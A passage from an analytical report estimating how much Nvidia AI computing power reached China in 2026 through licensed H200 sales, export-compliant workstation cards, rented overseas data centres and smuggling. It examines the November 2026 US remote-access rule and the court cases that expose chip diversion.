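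The middle estimate leaves between 29,000 and 92,000 sold chips unaccounted for. They could have been in Hong Kong, in transit, or with companies whose deliveries nobody reported. The last possibility is plausible because Washington had reportedly cleared about ten Chinese companies to buy H200s, and 10,000 chips for each would make 100,000, well within the range of Nvidia's sales. However, "several" would be an odd way to describe ten companies, and Beijing had reportedly wanted most of the chips kept off the mainland.

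Street prices are also evidence that the number was small compared with demand. The price of a server tripled, which would have been unlikely if H200s had been arriving freely. But prices can't show whether the number was 40,000 or 100,000, because either would leave most of the two million orders unfilled. The memory shortage that Kress described in August as "extreme pricing conditions" may also have caused part of the increase, since servers contain a lot of memory.

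The estimates omit chips that arrived by other routes. AsiaOne cites three people who said small quantities had reached China through intermediaries and indirect routes, but gives no figure. Some could be licensed chips that a buyer resold, but others may never have had a licence.

The middle estimate is also 30,000 to 60,000 in H100-equivalents. The roughly 1.4 million H20s that Nvidia sold between the start of 2024 and the April 2025 ban had the combined arithmetic speed of about 207,000 H100s. Licensed H200 sales therefore added perhaps 14% to 29% as much arithmetic speed as the H20s had. If 600,000 H200s really were in Hong Kong and Beijing let them all in, they would add almost three times as much as the H20s did.

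The H200s that reached mainland China add little to the country's total computing power. The Council on Foreign Relations estimated that three million H200s would exceed everything China could produce itself until 2028 or 2029, and the middle estimate of 30,000 to 60,000 delivered is 1% to 2% of that quantity. A national total would also have to include older Nvidia chips, Chinese chips already running, and smuggled chips, whose number is especially uncertain. If that total were one million H100-equivalents, 30,000 to 60,000 H200s would make up 3% to 6% of it, and the share would shrink in proportion as the total grew.

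These percentages could understate how much the chips matter to their owners. Ten thousand H200s would give one company a substantial training cluster, and the July policy reportedly reserved the chips for training.

### A forecast of zero

On 26 August Nvidia (2026) forecast revenue of $108 billion, plus or minus 2%, for the quarter to October and wrote that it was "not assuming any Data Center compute revenue from China". It then sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China.

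Nvidia was already shipping H200s when it excluded China from its forecast, so the forecast was not a prediction that sales would be zero. It published the forecast a month into the quarter, eight days after the Financial Times had reported deliveries to ByteDance and Tencent. On the call that day, Kress mentioned "current Hopper shipments", which earned less than the company's usual margin, and moments later excluded China from the outlook because of "ongoing geopolitical uncertainty".

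Leaving China out of its forecast protected Nvidia from a miss if Beijing or Washington stopped the trade, which either could have done within days. Investors punish a company much more for missing its forecast than they reward it for including a risky sale, and Nvidia had already lost billions of dollars of H20 sales to such a halt in April 2025.

| Quarter ended | China data-centre chips in the forecast | Licensed sales to China |
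|---|---|---|
| 26 October 2025 | No H20s | About $50 million |
| 25 October 2026 | None | $2.4 billion |
| 31 January 2027 | None | Not yet known |

The same assumption preceded both $50 million and $2.4 billion in sales, so it is almost useless for estimating volume. An analyst who had entered zero for the October quarter would have missed around 89,000 chips, probably most of the licensed H200s sold to date.

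No one could have spotted the Chinese sales in Nvidia's total revenue before the company disclosed them. Revenue was $115.8 billion, $7.8 billion above the midpoint of its forecast, and sales to China made up less than a third of the difference. Without them, revenue would still have exceeded the top of the forecast range by more than $3 billion.

### The halt

On 17 November Kress told investors that Nvidia was "no longer shipping licenced Hopper data centre products to China" (quoted by AsiaOne) and had no current plans for further shipments. Kress did not explain the decision or say whether it was permanent.

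This forecast of zero is much stronger evidence than the one in August because it came with a statement that shipments had ended. The statement didn't include a date, so the last chip could have left in September, or in early November, after the quarter had closed. If Nvidia sold any after 25 October, those sales will first appear in its results for the quarter ending 31 January.

It is also unclear who ended the trade. In August Nvidia had told investors that the Chinese government was restricting sales and that the company had been unable to sell all the chips its licences covered. Those restrictions would explain slow sales, but sales had just grown to at least 2.7 times the previous quarter's level. New American restrictions are another possible cause. 东方财富网's *英伟达财报电话会* (2026), a Chinese report on the November call, lists new American export-control rules among the uncertainties facing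 the company, along with the change of management and pressure on margins, but does not identify them as the cause. Nvidia may also have decided that the business was no longer worthwhile. The tariff had made these chips less profitable than its other products, and the company had more orders elsewhere than it could fill.

Each cause would affect the chips differently. If Beijing had blocked the shipments, Nvidia could resume them as soon as Beijing allowed it, provided the American licences were still valid. A change of policy in Washington could make those licences unusable. If Nvidia itself had decided to stop, the H200s set aside for China would probably go to other customers, and Chinese companies that had paid in advance would be owed refunds.

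With sales halted, Nvidia's billed sales will stay below $3.3 billion unless it made late sales or resumes selling. The number of H200s in mainland China could still rise, because Chinese companies could bring in chips they had already bought and left in Hong Kong. Under the middle estimate, up to 92,000 H200s could reach the mainland this way, and they would not add to Nvidia's revenue.

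## Which legal supplies of computing power does a count of licensed chips miss?

When Nvidia stopped shipping licensed chips in November 2026, Chinese companies still had two legal sources of Nvidia computing power. They could buy cards slow enough to need no US licence, or rent much faster chips in other countries. A count of H20 or H200 licences misses both, and the rented chips probably provided far more computing power than the licensed ones.

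### Three million workstation cards

On 20 October, Reuters' *ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent place over US$35 billion worth of Nvidia chip orders* (2026) reported that the three companies had ordered more than 3 million of Nvidia's new RTX Pro 5500 cards. At a list price of about $11,400 each, the orders total over $35 billion. Two of Reuters' sources said that orders from all Chinese customers exceeded 6 million cards. Nvidia designed the 5500 for workstations (powerful desktop computers for professionals), but it is among the fastest Nvidia chips that Chinese companies can still buy.

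The companies had not confirmed the orders, according to HardverFokusz.hu's *Milliárdos Nvidia-rendelés Kínából* (2026). Stan (2026) reports in *Nvidia blames “outdated” curbs as China orders $35bn of RTX PRO 5500s* that Nvidia responded by blaming "outdated" export curbs.

To compare these cards with H200s, we need their total processing performance (TPP). HardverFokusz.hu lists the 5500 with 84 GB of memory and the same number of CUDA cores (Nvidia's general-purpose processing units) as the RTX 5090, Nvidia's top gaming card. The number of CUDA cores is a poor guide to speed in AI work, which runs mostly on separate tensor cores that Nvidia can slow down for the Chinese market. Nvidia did this with an earlier gaming card, the RTX 5090 D, which has as many CUDA cores as the 5090 but a TPP of about 4,750 instead of 6,700.

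The export rules provide a better estimate. A chip that Nvidia neither designs nor markets for data centres can generally go to China without a licence if its TPP is below 4,800. Since the 5500 is export-compliant, its TPP should be under that limit, which makes each card worth at most 0.30 H100-equivalents (4,800 ÷ 15,832). The order for 3 million cards is then worth at most about 910,000 H100-equivalents. That is less than half the computing speed of the two million H200s that Chinese companies had reportedly ordered by January, but several times the computing speed of the H200s Nvidia sold them.

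The buyers were offering $11,400 a card, or at least $37,600 per H100-equivalent, about 40% more than the reported price of an H200. Companies would be unlikely to pay that much for slower chips if they could get enough H200s.

The estimate ignores memory, which partly explains the price. The 5500 has about 7.4 GB of memory per $1,000, while an H200 at $27,000 has 5.2 GB. More memory per dollar is useful for running a trained model, which has to fit in memory. However, the 5500 uses GDDR7 graphics memory, which is much slower than the H200's memory. The RTX 5090, which also uses GDDR7, moves 1.8 terabytes a second, compared with 4.8 for the H200.

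It also ignores the links between chips. A model with 700 billion parameters, stored at eight bits each, takes up 700 GB. It needs at least nine 5500s or five H200s, and the chips have to exchange intermediate results for every word of an answer. H200s can do this at 900 GB a second over Nvidia's own connections. Nvidia's recent workstation cards lack those connections and use a computer's standard slots, which carry about 128 GB a second. Slow links matter even more in training. A million H100-equivalents of workstation cards could answer many users' requests with small and medium-sized models, but they would be a poor substitute for a million H100s in training a large one.

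### How many cards will arrive

Nvidia told customers it could not guarantee their orders. One of Reuters' sources said partners might receive only 5% to 10% of what they had requested, and another said Nvidia could make no more than 3 million cards for the whole world in 2027. On 4 November, Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia can only fulfill 1% of China’s massive $70 billion GPU order* cited a lower figure from Bloomberg, whose unnamed sources expected "some tens of thousands, or roughly 1%" to arrive over the next few months. At $11,000 each, $70 billion of orders is about 6.4 million cards, and 1% of that is 64,000.

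| | Cards | H100-equivalents, at most |
|---|---|---|
| Ordered by ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent | 3 million | 910,000 |
| If Nvidia fills 10% of those orders | 300,000 | 91,000 |
| If Nvidia fills 5% of those orders | 150,000 | 45,000 |
| Expected over a few months, all Chinese buyers | about 64,000 | 19,000 |

The two reports may not conflict, because Reuters gave no deadline for its percentages and Bloomberg's covered only a few months. Both describe expected deliveries, and there is no public count of the cards that have arrived.

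The orders probably overstate demand as well. A company that wants 100,000 cards and expects to receive a tenth of its order has reason to order a million. Nvidia's warnings about shortages may therefore have made the orders larger.

It is also unclear whether Beijing will let the cards in. In September 2025 the Financial Times reported that China's internet regulator had told companies including ByteDance and Alibaba to stop testing an earlier export-compliant card, the RTX Pro 6000D, and cancel their orders. Some companies had planned to buy tens of thousands, though Reuters reported weak demand the same month. Nvidia had offered the card to Chinese companies that year for around $7,000. According to Reuters, its memory bandwidth was 1,398 gigabytes a second, just below the 1,400 at which Washington's April 2025 restriction applied.

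A year later, buyers were asking for millions of a similar card at a higher price. Their need for computing power had evidently grown, but the demand doesn't show that the regulator had changed its mind. Large companies would be unlikely to order this many cards if they were certain customs officers would turn them away, although an order they can cancel costs them little.

The cards are hard to count mainly because they can go directly from Asian factories to China. They don't need the American laboratory test required for the H200, and they are too slow to fall under the 25% tariff that applies to it. BIS receives no licence applications for them and has no count of its own. Nvidia, its distributors and Chinese customs officers know the numbers, but the public would see only Chinese import totals that mix these cards with other computer parts.

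Nvidia's accounts could provide a clue if it books the cards with its other workstation products. In fiscal 2026 it reported those under "professional visualization", separately from data-centre chips, and they brought in $760 million in the quarter to October 2025. At $11,000 each, 64,000 cards would bring in about $700 million, nearly doubling that figure if all were sold in one quarter. If Nvidia counted them as data-centre products because the buyers install them in servers, they would add less than 1% to data-centre revenue, which reached $107.6 billion in the quarter to October 2026. Direct sales to ByteDance or Tencent would also appear in Nvidia's revenue from customers based in China.

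Some estimates of the Nvidia chips in China leave out export-compliant products, even when they include smuggled chips. *Nvidia and the World Without Jensen* (Patel, Doug and colleagues, 2026), for example, excludes the chips that Nvidia designed to get around the US rules.

### Renting chips in Malaysia

A Chinese company can train a model on chips without owning them or bringing them into China. It can contract with a data centre in Malaysia, send its program and data over the internet, and download the trained model. The chips go from the factory to Malaysia and stay there, so they never pass through Chinese customs and Chinese import controls don't apply.

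The US Bureau of Industry and Security advised in January 2009 that providing computing power over a network was not subject to its export rules, and it repeated that view in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*. A company headquartered in China needed a licence to buy advanced chips for its own data centre abroad, but not to rent them from an owner based outside China. Renting also gave it access to Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, which the US government did not allow Nvidia to sell to China.

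Malaysia became a major location for this business. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, summarises a Wall Street Journal investigation that described large data centres from Johor to Senawang as a key source of Nvidia computing power for China's leading AI companies. Parekh argues that the US government had chosen this system, and for good reasons. One argument for it is that the chips stay in a third country, where Washington can cut off new supplies if it objects to how they are used. However, a model trained in Johor is as useful to its Chinese owner as one trained in Shanghai, and the owner can download it in hours.

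The records of this trade are spread across several countries and companies:

- Customs authorities in the host country record the arrival of the servers.
- The data-centre operator has the rental contracts and knows how many chips each customer uses.
- Lenders keep records of the equipment that secures their loans.
- Nvidia and the server makers know who bought the chips, but not necessarily who rents them.

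Outsiders can learn a lot from customs records. Bloomberg used them to find that Speedmatrix, Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary, had received at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware, or about 136,000 chips, according to Dubitsky (2026), in *Nvidia*. The Financial Times found that Alibaba's Singapore arm had lent Speedmatrix money, with the whole business as collateral. Dubitsky's article is a polemic against Nvidia's management, but these findings come from Bloomberg and the Financial Times.

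If each of the 136,000 chips was at least as fast as an H100, this one company received more computing power than the 89,000 to 122,000 H200s that Nvidia sold under licence provide. Chinese customers did not necessarily have access to all of it. Customs records show that the chips arrived in Malaysia, but not how many of them Chinese customers rented or whether all of them stayed there. A loan from Alibaba suggests a commercial interest in the company, but does not show how many chips Alibaba used.

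Trade statistics for China help even less. In *No Red Flags*, Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) use them to trace expensive servers that reached China through other countries, but note that their figures exclude chips that Malaysian companies rent out remotely. They add that Chinese companies can legally build data centres in the United States and use them from abroad. The chips in those data centres may never leave the United States, whose export controls are supposed to apply.

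Nvidia tried to limit the rental business before the government did. *Nvidia tells cloud partners to cap Chinese business at 49%, FT reports* (Stan, 2026) reported on 3 November that Nvidia was telling data-centre partners to sell at least 51% of their services to companies from outside China. The request suggests that Chinese customers were taking a large share at some partners, or that Nvidia feared they would. But the percentage doesn't show how many chips are involved. A data centre with 100,000 H100s could keep to the cap and still rent 49,000 of them to Chinese companies, which is close to the number of H200s that had probably reached the mainland under licence.

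### The rule of 16 November

Two weeks later, the US government published a far stricter limit. It filed the rule for public inspection on 16 November 2026, and the rule took effect three days later. As an interim final rule, it applies while the public has 60 days to comment. A press release from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), says that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed BIS to issue it. A recent executive order replaced the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence".

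The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) creates two separate licence requirements. The first depends on who uses the computing power. Exporters need a licence if they know that advanced chips are going to a data centre outside the United States that will give companies from China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo access to a "significant volume" of computing power. This applies whether the access is direct or through a middleman, and a company counts as Chinese if its ultimate parent has its headquarters in China.

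The limit is a combined TPP of 12 million, equal to about 758 H100s at 15,832 each, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). A cluster of 10,000 H200s, the number that ByteDance and Tencent each reportedly received in August, has about 13 times the limit. To stop operators from splitting up a cluster to stay under the limit, the rule adds together the TPP of data centres that are networked to share work as one system. An operator whose sites do not share work might still keep each one under the limit.

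Under the second requirement, exporters need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where the government sees a higher risk that someone will divert them. Companies with an American parent are exempt if the exporter reports the shipments.

The rule also covers chips that are already abroad. If a data centre starts serving Chinese companies above the limit after it has received its chips, its owner or operator needs a licence. Data centres that were already doing so have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get one or "face future export restrictions". BIS will decide these applications case by case, so it could allow some of the business to continue.

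One large exemption lets operators run commercial recommender systems, which choose the products or videos a user sees, without this licence. That matters to a company like ByteDance, whose apps depend on recommendations. It also makes the licence harder to enforce, because an operator can use the same chips to recommend videos and train a language model on the same day.

The legality of some earlier rentals is now in dispute. Morrison Foerster calls the new rule's claims about the legal status of past arrangements "significant but contestable". BIS had said twice that remote computing was outside its rules, so a data centre that relied on this advice would have a reasonable defence, at least if it had not concealed its customers when it bought the chips.

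The investment bank Jefferies estimated that the new rules would reduce Nvidia's data-centre revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion in the following year, according to ServerNews' *NVIDIA больше не будет продавать Китаю ускорители H200* (2026). This is about 10% to 14% of Nvidia's annualised October-quarter data-centre revenue. Kress expected no effect on total revenue because other customers were waiting for the same chips. Both could be right, since Nvidia can sell the chips to other customers, but Chinese companies would still lose access to them.

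Companies seem to have taken the rule seriously. Nanos and colleagues cite reports that Nvidia told its manufacturers to stop sending AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries, that data centres with Chinese tenants were trying to sell their chips, and that banks had suspended loans for related projects.

### What a licence count gets wrong

Jefferies' estimate gives a rough idea of the size of the rental business. It is 13 to 19 times Nvidia's total licensed H200 sales of less than $3.3 billion. However, it is a forecast of lost sales, not a measure of how much computing power Chinese companies were already renting. It may also include sales to customers with no Chinese business who could not get a licence for one of the five countries.

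| Source of computing power | Best available indication of size | Who can see it | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licensed H200s | 89,000–122,000 sold by 25 October 2026 | BIS, customs officers, Nvidia | Nvidia's quarterly figures; approvals that Congress released |
| RTX Pro 5500 | About 64,000 cards expected, at most 19,000 H100-equivalents | Nvidia, distributors, Chinese customs | Press reports |
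| Chips rented abroad | $44–62 billion of Nvidia's revenue at risk in a year | Operators, their customers and lenders; BIS if they apply for licences | Press investigations, customs data in some host countries |

In May 2026, BIS had approved 879,868 chips for China, but Nvidia had shipped almost none of them, so the licences greatly overstated the country's gain in computing power. By October, Nvidia's sales had added only about 100,000 H100-equivalents. That figure was a good count of licensed chips but probably a serious underestimate of China's total gain.

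How serious this omission is depends on how much rented capacity Chinese companies added during the year, which nobody has published. The table shows three hypothetical amounts, each combined with 100,000 licensed H200s and a generous estimate of 20,000 H100-equivalents from workstation cards. It excludes smuggled chips and chips made in China.

| Rented capacity added in 2026 (H100-equivalents) | Total added | Share that licences would show |
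|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 220,000 | 45% |
| 500,000 | 620,000 | 16% |
| 1,000,000 | 1,120,000 | 9% |

Even with the lowest amount, which is less than Megaspeed's reported purchases, the total is more than twice what licences would show. The highest amount is also plausible. At $27,000 per H100-equivalent, the low end of Jefferies' estimate would buy about 1.6 million in a year. Accounting for the better speed per dollar of Nvidia's newer chips would raise that number, while excluding revenue from networking equipment would lower it.

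The licence count was also misleading about the change in November. Nvidia's halt ended a trade worth $2.4 billion a quarter, but the rule filed the day before threatened $11 billion to $15.5 billion of Nvidia sales a quarter, about five to six times as much. A person watching licences would have recorded the halt as the major loss for China. The expected workstation cards could replace only about a fifth of the computing speed China had gained from one quarter of H200 sales.

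In 2027, the count could have the opposite error and overstate growth in supply. If BIS grants licences to data centres that already serve Chinese companies, the number of licensed chips will jump, but those companies will gain no computing power because they already use the chips.

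## How visible is smuggling compared with licensed sales?

Some chips reach Chinese users in breach of US export rules. This covert flow is much harder to count than licensed sales, and it is probably larger. *Diversion and resale* (2026), by the research organisation Epoch AI, estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a wide 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate is about three times the combined arithmetic speed of the H20s that Nvidia sold between the start of 2024 and the April 2025 ban, and five to seven times that of the 89,000 to 122,000 H200s it later sold under licence.

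### Estimating a trade that nobody declares

Two earlier figures are also widely used. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Grunewald and Fist, 2025), written for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, estimates the number of chips smuggled in 2024. The Financial Times reported in July 2025 that smugglers had moved at least $1 billion of Nvidia chips into China in the three months after Washington tightened export controls (cited in BNN Bloomberg, *Nvidia AI chips worth US$1 billion entered China despite U.S. curbs*, 2025).

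| Estimate | Period | Central figure | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | About 140,000 chips | 10,000 to several hundred thousand |
| Financial Times | About three months from April 2025 | At least $1 billion | None given |
| Epoch AI | 2024 and 2025 | 660,000 H100-equivalents | 290,000 to 1.6 million |

Grunewald and Fist used press investigations and online advertisements. They found 132 listings for restricted chips on three Chinese websites, 57 for whole servers and 75 for single cards. Among sellers who mentioned their stock, server sellers had an average of about 1,200 chips and card sellers about 400. Applying these averages to every listing gives 98,400 chips (57 × 1,200 + 75 × 400), which matches the stock of around 100,000 they report for December 2024. They treated this as evidence of a market rather than a count, because some listings were probably fake and large buyers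 tend to negotiate directly with suppliers.

The estimate of 140,000 is very uncertain because it comes from a model that multiplies uncertain quantities, such as the number of sellers and how many chips each sells in a year. Epoch used the same approach for part of its study, assuming 38 to 150 sellers in 2024, each selling 204 to 12,000 chips.

| Assumption | Sellers | Chips per seller | Chips in the year |
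|---|---|---|---|
| Both at the low end | 38 | 204 | About 7,800 |
| Both in the middle | 75 | 1,565 | About 117,000 |
| Both at the high end | 150 | 12,000 | 1.8 million |

The middle row uses geometric means, which suit skewed ranges. The two extremes are unlikely to occur together, so the published ranges are narrower than the table's. The middle row is a little below the published central figures, and Epoch then adds some chips for buyers who bypass these sellers. If journalists had happened to interview sellers twice as large, the central estimate would have doubled.

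Epoch's other method starts from known cases. It lists 12 alleged schemes from indictments and press investigations, with about 282,000 H100-equivalents between them. Two of them make up 89% of that total. One involves servers from Supermicro, an American manufacturer, and the other involves Megaspeed, the Singapore company with data centres in Malaysia. Epoch reduces the total to allow for false or exaggerated allegations, then scales it up for smuggling that nobody has detected. A simplified version of the calculation, using the middle of Epoch's assumptions, shows where the width comes from:

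| Step | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|
| All alleged cases | 282,000 |
| Count three-quarters of the Supermicro case and half of the Megaspeed case | 191,000 |
| Take off 20% for inaccurate reports | 153,000 |
| If investigators and journalists detect 80% of smuggling | 191,000 |
| If they detect 25% | 612,000 |
| If they detect 10% | 1,530,000 |

Epoch's full simulation gives a median of about 530,000 for this method, with a 90% range of 180,000 to 1.6 million. Changing only the detection rate in the simple version almost reproduces that range. Nobody has measured this rate for chips. Epoch chose 25% partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud, for which it gives detection rates of 25% and 33%. A note in the same study gives the top of the detection range as 60% instead of 80%, which would raise the lowest result in the table to about 255,000.

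The seller-based method gives a median of about 700,000. Epoch combined the two results into its estimate of 660,000, which has a narrower range than either result alone. The narrower range is justified only if the two methods' errors differ, but both methods use a few of the same cases.

The agreement between organisations is also weaker evidence than it looks. Epoch took its seller model largely from CNAS. Epoch says a third estimate, 452,000 H100-equivalents by ChinaTalk analyst Aqib Zakaria, started from the CNAS figure. If CNAS misjudged the typical seller, all three totals are probably wrong in the same direction.

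The Financial Times figure is different because its reporters drew on sales contracts, company filings and people with direct knowledge of the deals. Export Compliance Daily's *$1 Billion of Advanced Nvidia Chips Smuggled to China Earlier This Year* (2025) quotes the newspaper's description of the shipments in those contracts as "estimated to be more than" $1 billion, so even this minimum is partly an estimate. The figure covers only the sales that reporters could find, and one seller accounted for almost $400 million of it.

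Epoch converts the $1 billion into about 24,000 chips, or 44,000 H100-equivalents, assuming just over half were Blackwell B200s. The usual $27,000 per chip would give the wrong count because the $1 billion reflects black-market prices, which Epoch thinks can be 1.5 to 2 times what a server maker charges. Nvidia told Reuters that building data centres with smuggled products was inefficient, which may be true but doesn't show how many chips arrived.

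### What prosecutors have made public

US court cases provide the most detailed evidence of smuggling, but they appear long after the chips have moved.

| Case | Value alleged | When | Made public | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operation Gatekeeper | At least $160 million, exported or attempted | October 2024 to May 2025 | December 2025 | 7 to 14 months |
| Liaw and others | At least $510 million diverted, out of $2.5 billion of purchases | Late April to mid-May 2025 for the $510 million | March 2026 | About 10 months |
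| Zheng and others | About $170 million, attempted | May 2023 to February 2024 | 2026 | About two years after the attempt failed |

The U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network* describes the Gatekeeper case, which involved H100s and H200s. A Houston company and its owner had pleaded guilty two months before the announcement, so the courts knew of the case before the public did. The department did not explain how the investigation began, but it said federal officers had detained some of the equipment.

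The largest case concerns Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder of Supermicro, and two other men. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, a company in Southeast Asia bought the $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025. The manufacturer audited that company in August 2025, and the Commerce Department carried out an inspection. Prosecutors allege that the defendants tried to deceive both. Epoch notes that BIS had stopped shipments to the buyer long before the charges became public, so officials had acted on suspicions that outsiders did not know about.

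Nvidia and Supermicro exposed the third scheme by tipping off law enforcement, according to The Daily Signal. The defendants had tried to order 750 servers, 600 of them with restricted chips. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged with Conspiring to Smuggle* names the accused as Stanley Yi Zheng, Matthew Kelly and Tommy Shad English.

On 8 December 2026 prosecutors added Shuwei Shao as a defendant in the Liaw case and connected the case to Megaspeed. They said the defendants had diverted servers "including on behalf of Megaspeed and its customers" (U.S. Department of Justice, *Three Defendants Charged In Superseding Indictment With Conspiring To Divert U.S. Technology*, 2026). This was apparently the first time US law enforcement had officially linked the company to chip smuggling (Oreskovic, *DOJ charges three tech executives in Nvidia chip smuggling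 scheme involving Megaspeed*, 2026). Liaw is awaiting trial, and the Justice Department considers Shao and the third defendant, Ruei-Tsang Chang, fugitives (Scribner, *DOJ alleges new Megaspeed ties to Nvidia chip smuggling scheme*, 2026).

Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025, according to Evertiq's *US confirms criminal export control investigation into Megaspeed* (2026). The public therefore waited 17 months for the government to confirm a criminal investigation, and another three weeks to learn of the connection to the Liaw case.

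The connection also matters for Epoch's estimate, because Epoch treated the two cases as separate in April. It calculated its Megaspeed figure by subtracting the roughly 86,000 chips that Nvidia found at Megaspeed's sites from the at least 136,000 that Megaspeed imported. If the missing 50,000 chips were in the servers from the Liaw case, Epoch counted them twice. Removing them from the simplified calculation above lowers the result at 25% detection from 612,000 to about 434,000. The overlap may be small or nonexistent, since Epoch believed Megaspeed had bought its chips from Nvidia and a different server maker.

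### Why court cases give a minimum

Prosecutions show only the smuggling that investigators discovered, could prove and chose to make public. Investigators miss much of the rest for several reasons, according to Grunewald and Fist. BIS had six export control officers for all of East, South and Southeast Asia, and reportedly only two Mandarin speakers on its staff in May 2024. Chinese law and a US-China agreement limit what BIS can investigate inside China. American companies face criminal penalties only for wilful violations, so they have little reason to look closely at what their customers do with the chips. The public total also excludes sealed cases and continuing investigations.

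The total keeps growing as older schemes come to light. For example, Law360's *Feds Claim Calif. Man Smuggled $300M In Servers To China* reports the arrest of a technology company owner for allegedly smuggling more than $300 million of servers. Catching a repeat offender can reveal years of earlier shipments. Recent smuggling is therefore probably the most undercounted, so a fall in cases for the latest year would not show that smuggling had declined.

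The headline value of a case can still overstate how many chips reached China. In the Gatekeeper case, $160 million would buy about 5,900 chips at $27,000 each, but that value includes attempted exports. Epoch counts only 1,776 chips as having reached China, based on the plea deal. The attempted purchases in the Zheng case appear to have produced no chips. In the Liaw case, most headlines cite $2.5 billion in servers. Prosecutors specifically allege that $510 million worth, about a fifth, went to China, though they also allege that most of the other servers ended up there. A safe minimum would include only chips whose arrival in China a court has found or a defendant has admitted, and it would be far below 282,000 H100-equivalents.

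Searches of open records find even less. C4ADS (2026), a Washington non-profit that investigates illicit networks, used Chinese government records and Southeast Asian trade data. It found that Chinese universities and research institutes had bought 56 restricted chips, worth $1.7 million, in about six months. It also found 50 diverted shipments between 2023 and 2025, worth about $13.4 million. The combined value is 0.6% of the value of the purchases in the Liaw case. C4ADS says its findings "almost certainly understate" the true volume, because it counted only chips that the documents named explicitly.

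### What a tripled price can show

The asking price of an eight-chip H200 server in mainland China roughly tripled in the year to October 2026, to more than 6 million yuan, or 750,000 yuan per chip. The price could have risen because smuggling became harder or because buyers wanted more chips, so the number of smuggled chips may have fallen or risen.

Suppose, to keep the arithmetic simple, that buyers spend a fixed amount each month and the price adjusts until every server sells.

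| Situation (invented numbers) | Buyers' monthly spending | Servers sold | Price per server |
|---|---|---|---|
| A year earlier | 2 billion yuan | 1,000 | 2 million yuan |
| Supply falls | 2 billion yuan | 333 | 6 million yuan |
| Demand rises | 6 billion yuan | 1,000 | 6 million yuan |
| Both rise | 12 billion yuan | 2,000 | 6 million yuan |

All three changes triple the price, but smuggling falls by two-thirds in one and doubles in another. Both supply and demand seem to have affected prices in 2026. AsiaOne reports that buyers turned to intermediaries because authorised supply was limited, while Chinese companies needed more computing power to meet demand for AI. Arrests could also have raised prices by making sellers charge more for the risk.

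The figure is not very reliable. It came from one person, and EconoTimes' *Hong Kong H200 Inventory Awaits Shipment as China Has Yet to Approve* (2026) notes that it was a quote, not a confirmed sale. The same article reports that on 21 October Northwestern Polytechnical University, in Xi'an, named a supplier for two H200 cards at 437,350 yuan each. That is about 40% less per chip than the server quote. The server price includes other components, and chips in servers often have faster connections than single cards, but a gap this large also suggests there was no single market price.

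The price would be more informative alongside a measure of quantity. Grunewald and Fist found that in 2024 smuggled chips cost little more than legal ones in the United States and arrived within weeks, which suggests a well-supplied market. Repeating their search of online listings every few months would show whether the number on offer fell as prices rose. If it did, scarcer supply would be the likelier explanation for the higher prices. Comparing Chinese prices with those in other countries on the same date would also help, because a worldwide rise in the cost of memory chips would affect both.

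### Do legal sales displace smuggling?

If Chinese companies can buy Nvidia chips legally, fewer of them should need smuggled ones. The best evidence comes from 2025. After Washington stopped H20 sales in April, Chinese distributors began selling large numbers of B200s in May, and the Financial Times found $1 billion of smuggled chips. Demand for smuggled chips appeared to fall when Washington reopened H20 sales that summer, according to Epoch. It is unclear whether that demand recovered after Beijing discouraged companies from buying the H20.

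However, Blackwell chips had also recently become available that spring, and the B200 was the most "sought-after" chip on China's black market, according to Quartz's *Restricted Nvidia AI chips worth $1 billion were reportedly smuggled into China*. A company that wanted a B200 might have bought one even if the much slower H20 had stayed on sale. The servers in the Liaw case were moving to China within weeks of the ban. Servers take time to order, assemble and ship, so the buyers had probably placed at least some of those orders while H20s were still available.

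A large legal supply did not end smuggling in 2024. Nvidia sold about 1 million H20s that year, equal to about 150,000 H100s in arithmetic speed. Epoch estimates that smugglers brought in another 159,000 H100-equivalents. The H20 met much of the demand for chips to answer users' requests, but companies training large models still had a reason to look for faster ones.

The H200 should be a better substitute, since it is a full-strength chip. Nvidia sold about 89,000 of them under licence in the quarter to October 2026. Epoch's central estimate for smuggling in 2025 is 480,000 H100-equivalents, or about 120,000 a quarter. If smuggling had otherwise continued at that rate, and each licensed H200 had replaced a smuggled chip of the same speed, smuggling would have fallen by almost three-quarters. There is no sign in prices of such a large drop in demand. But this was a weak test of whether licensed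 sales replace smuggling, because many of the licensed chips may not have reached the mainland and buyers had ordered far more than Nvidia delivered.

Blackwell prices, however, offer a little evidence that licensed sales relieved some of the pressure on H200s. A rack of B200s cost about $489,000, or 3.4 million yuan, on the black market in mid-2025, Quartz reports. By October 2026 sellers were asking more than 20 million yuan for a Blackwell server, nearly six times as much, while the price of an H200 server had only tripled. Chinese companies had no legal way to import Blackwell chips, so licensed sales would not have met demand for them directly. The comparison is rough because the two periods differ by a few months and the later quote may be for a more powerful Blackwell model.

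Legal sales also cannot displace smuggling to buyers who have no chance of getting a licence. Prosecutors say some of Megaspeed's customers had ties to the Chinese military, and the H200 rule excludes military users. Legal sales probably reduce smuggling when the legal chip is good enough, available in quantity and open to the same buyers. The H20 was not good enough for companies training large models, and the H200 was never sold in sufficient quantity.

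### Do legal sales give smuggling cover?

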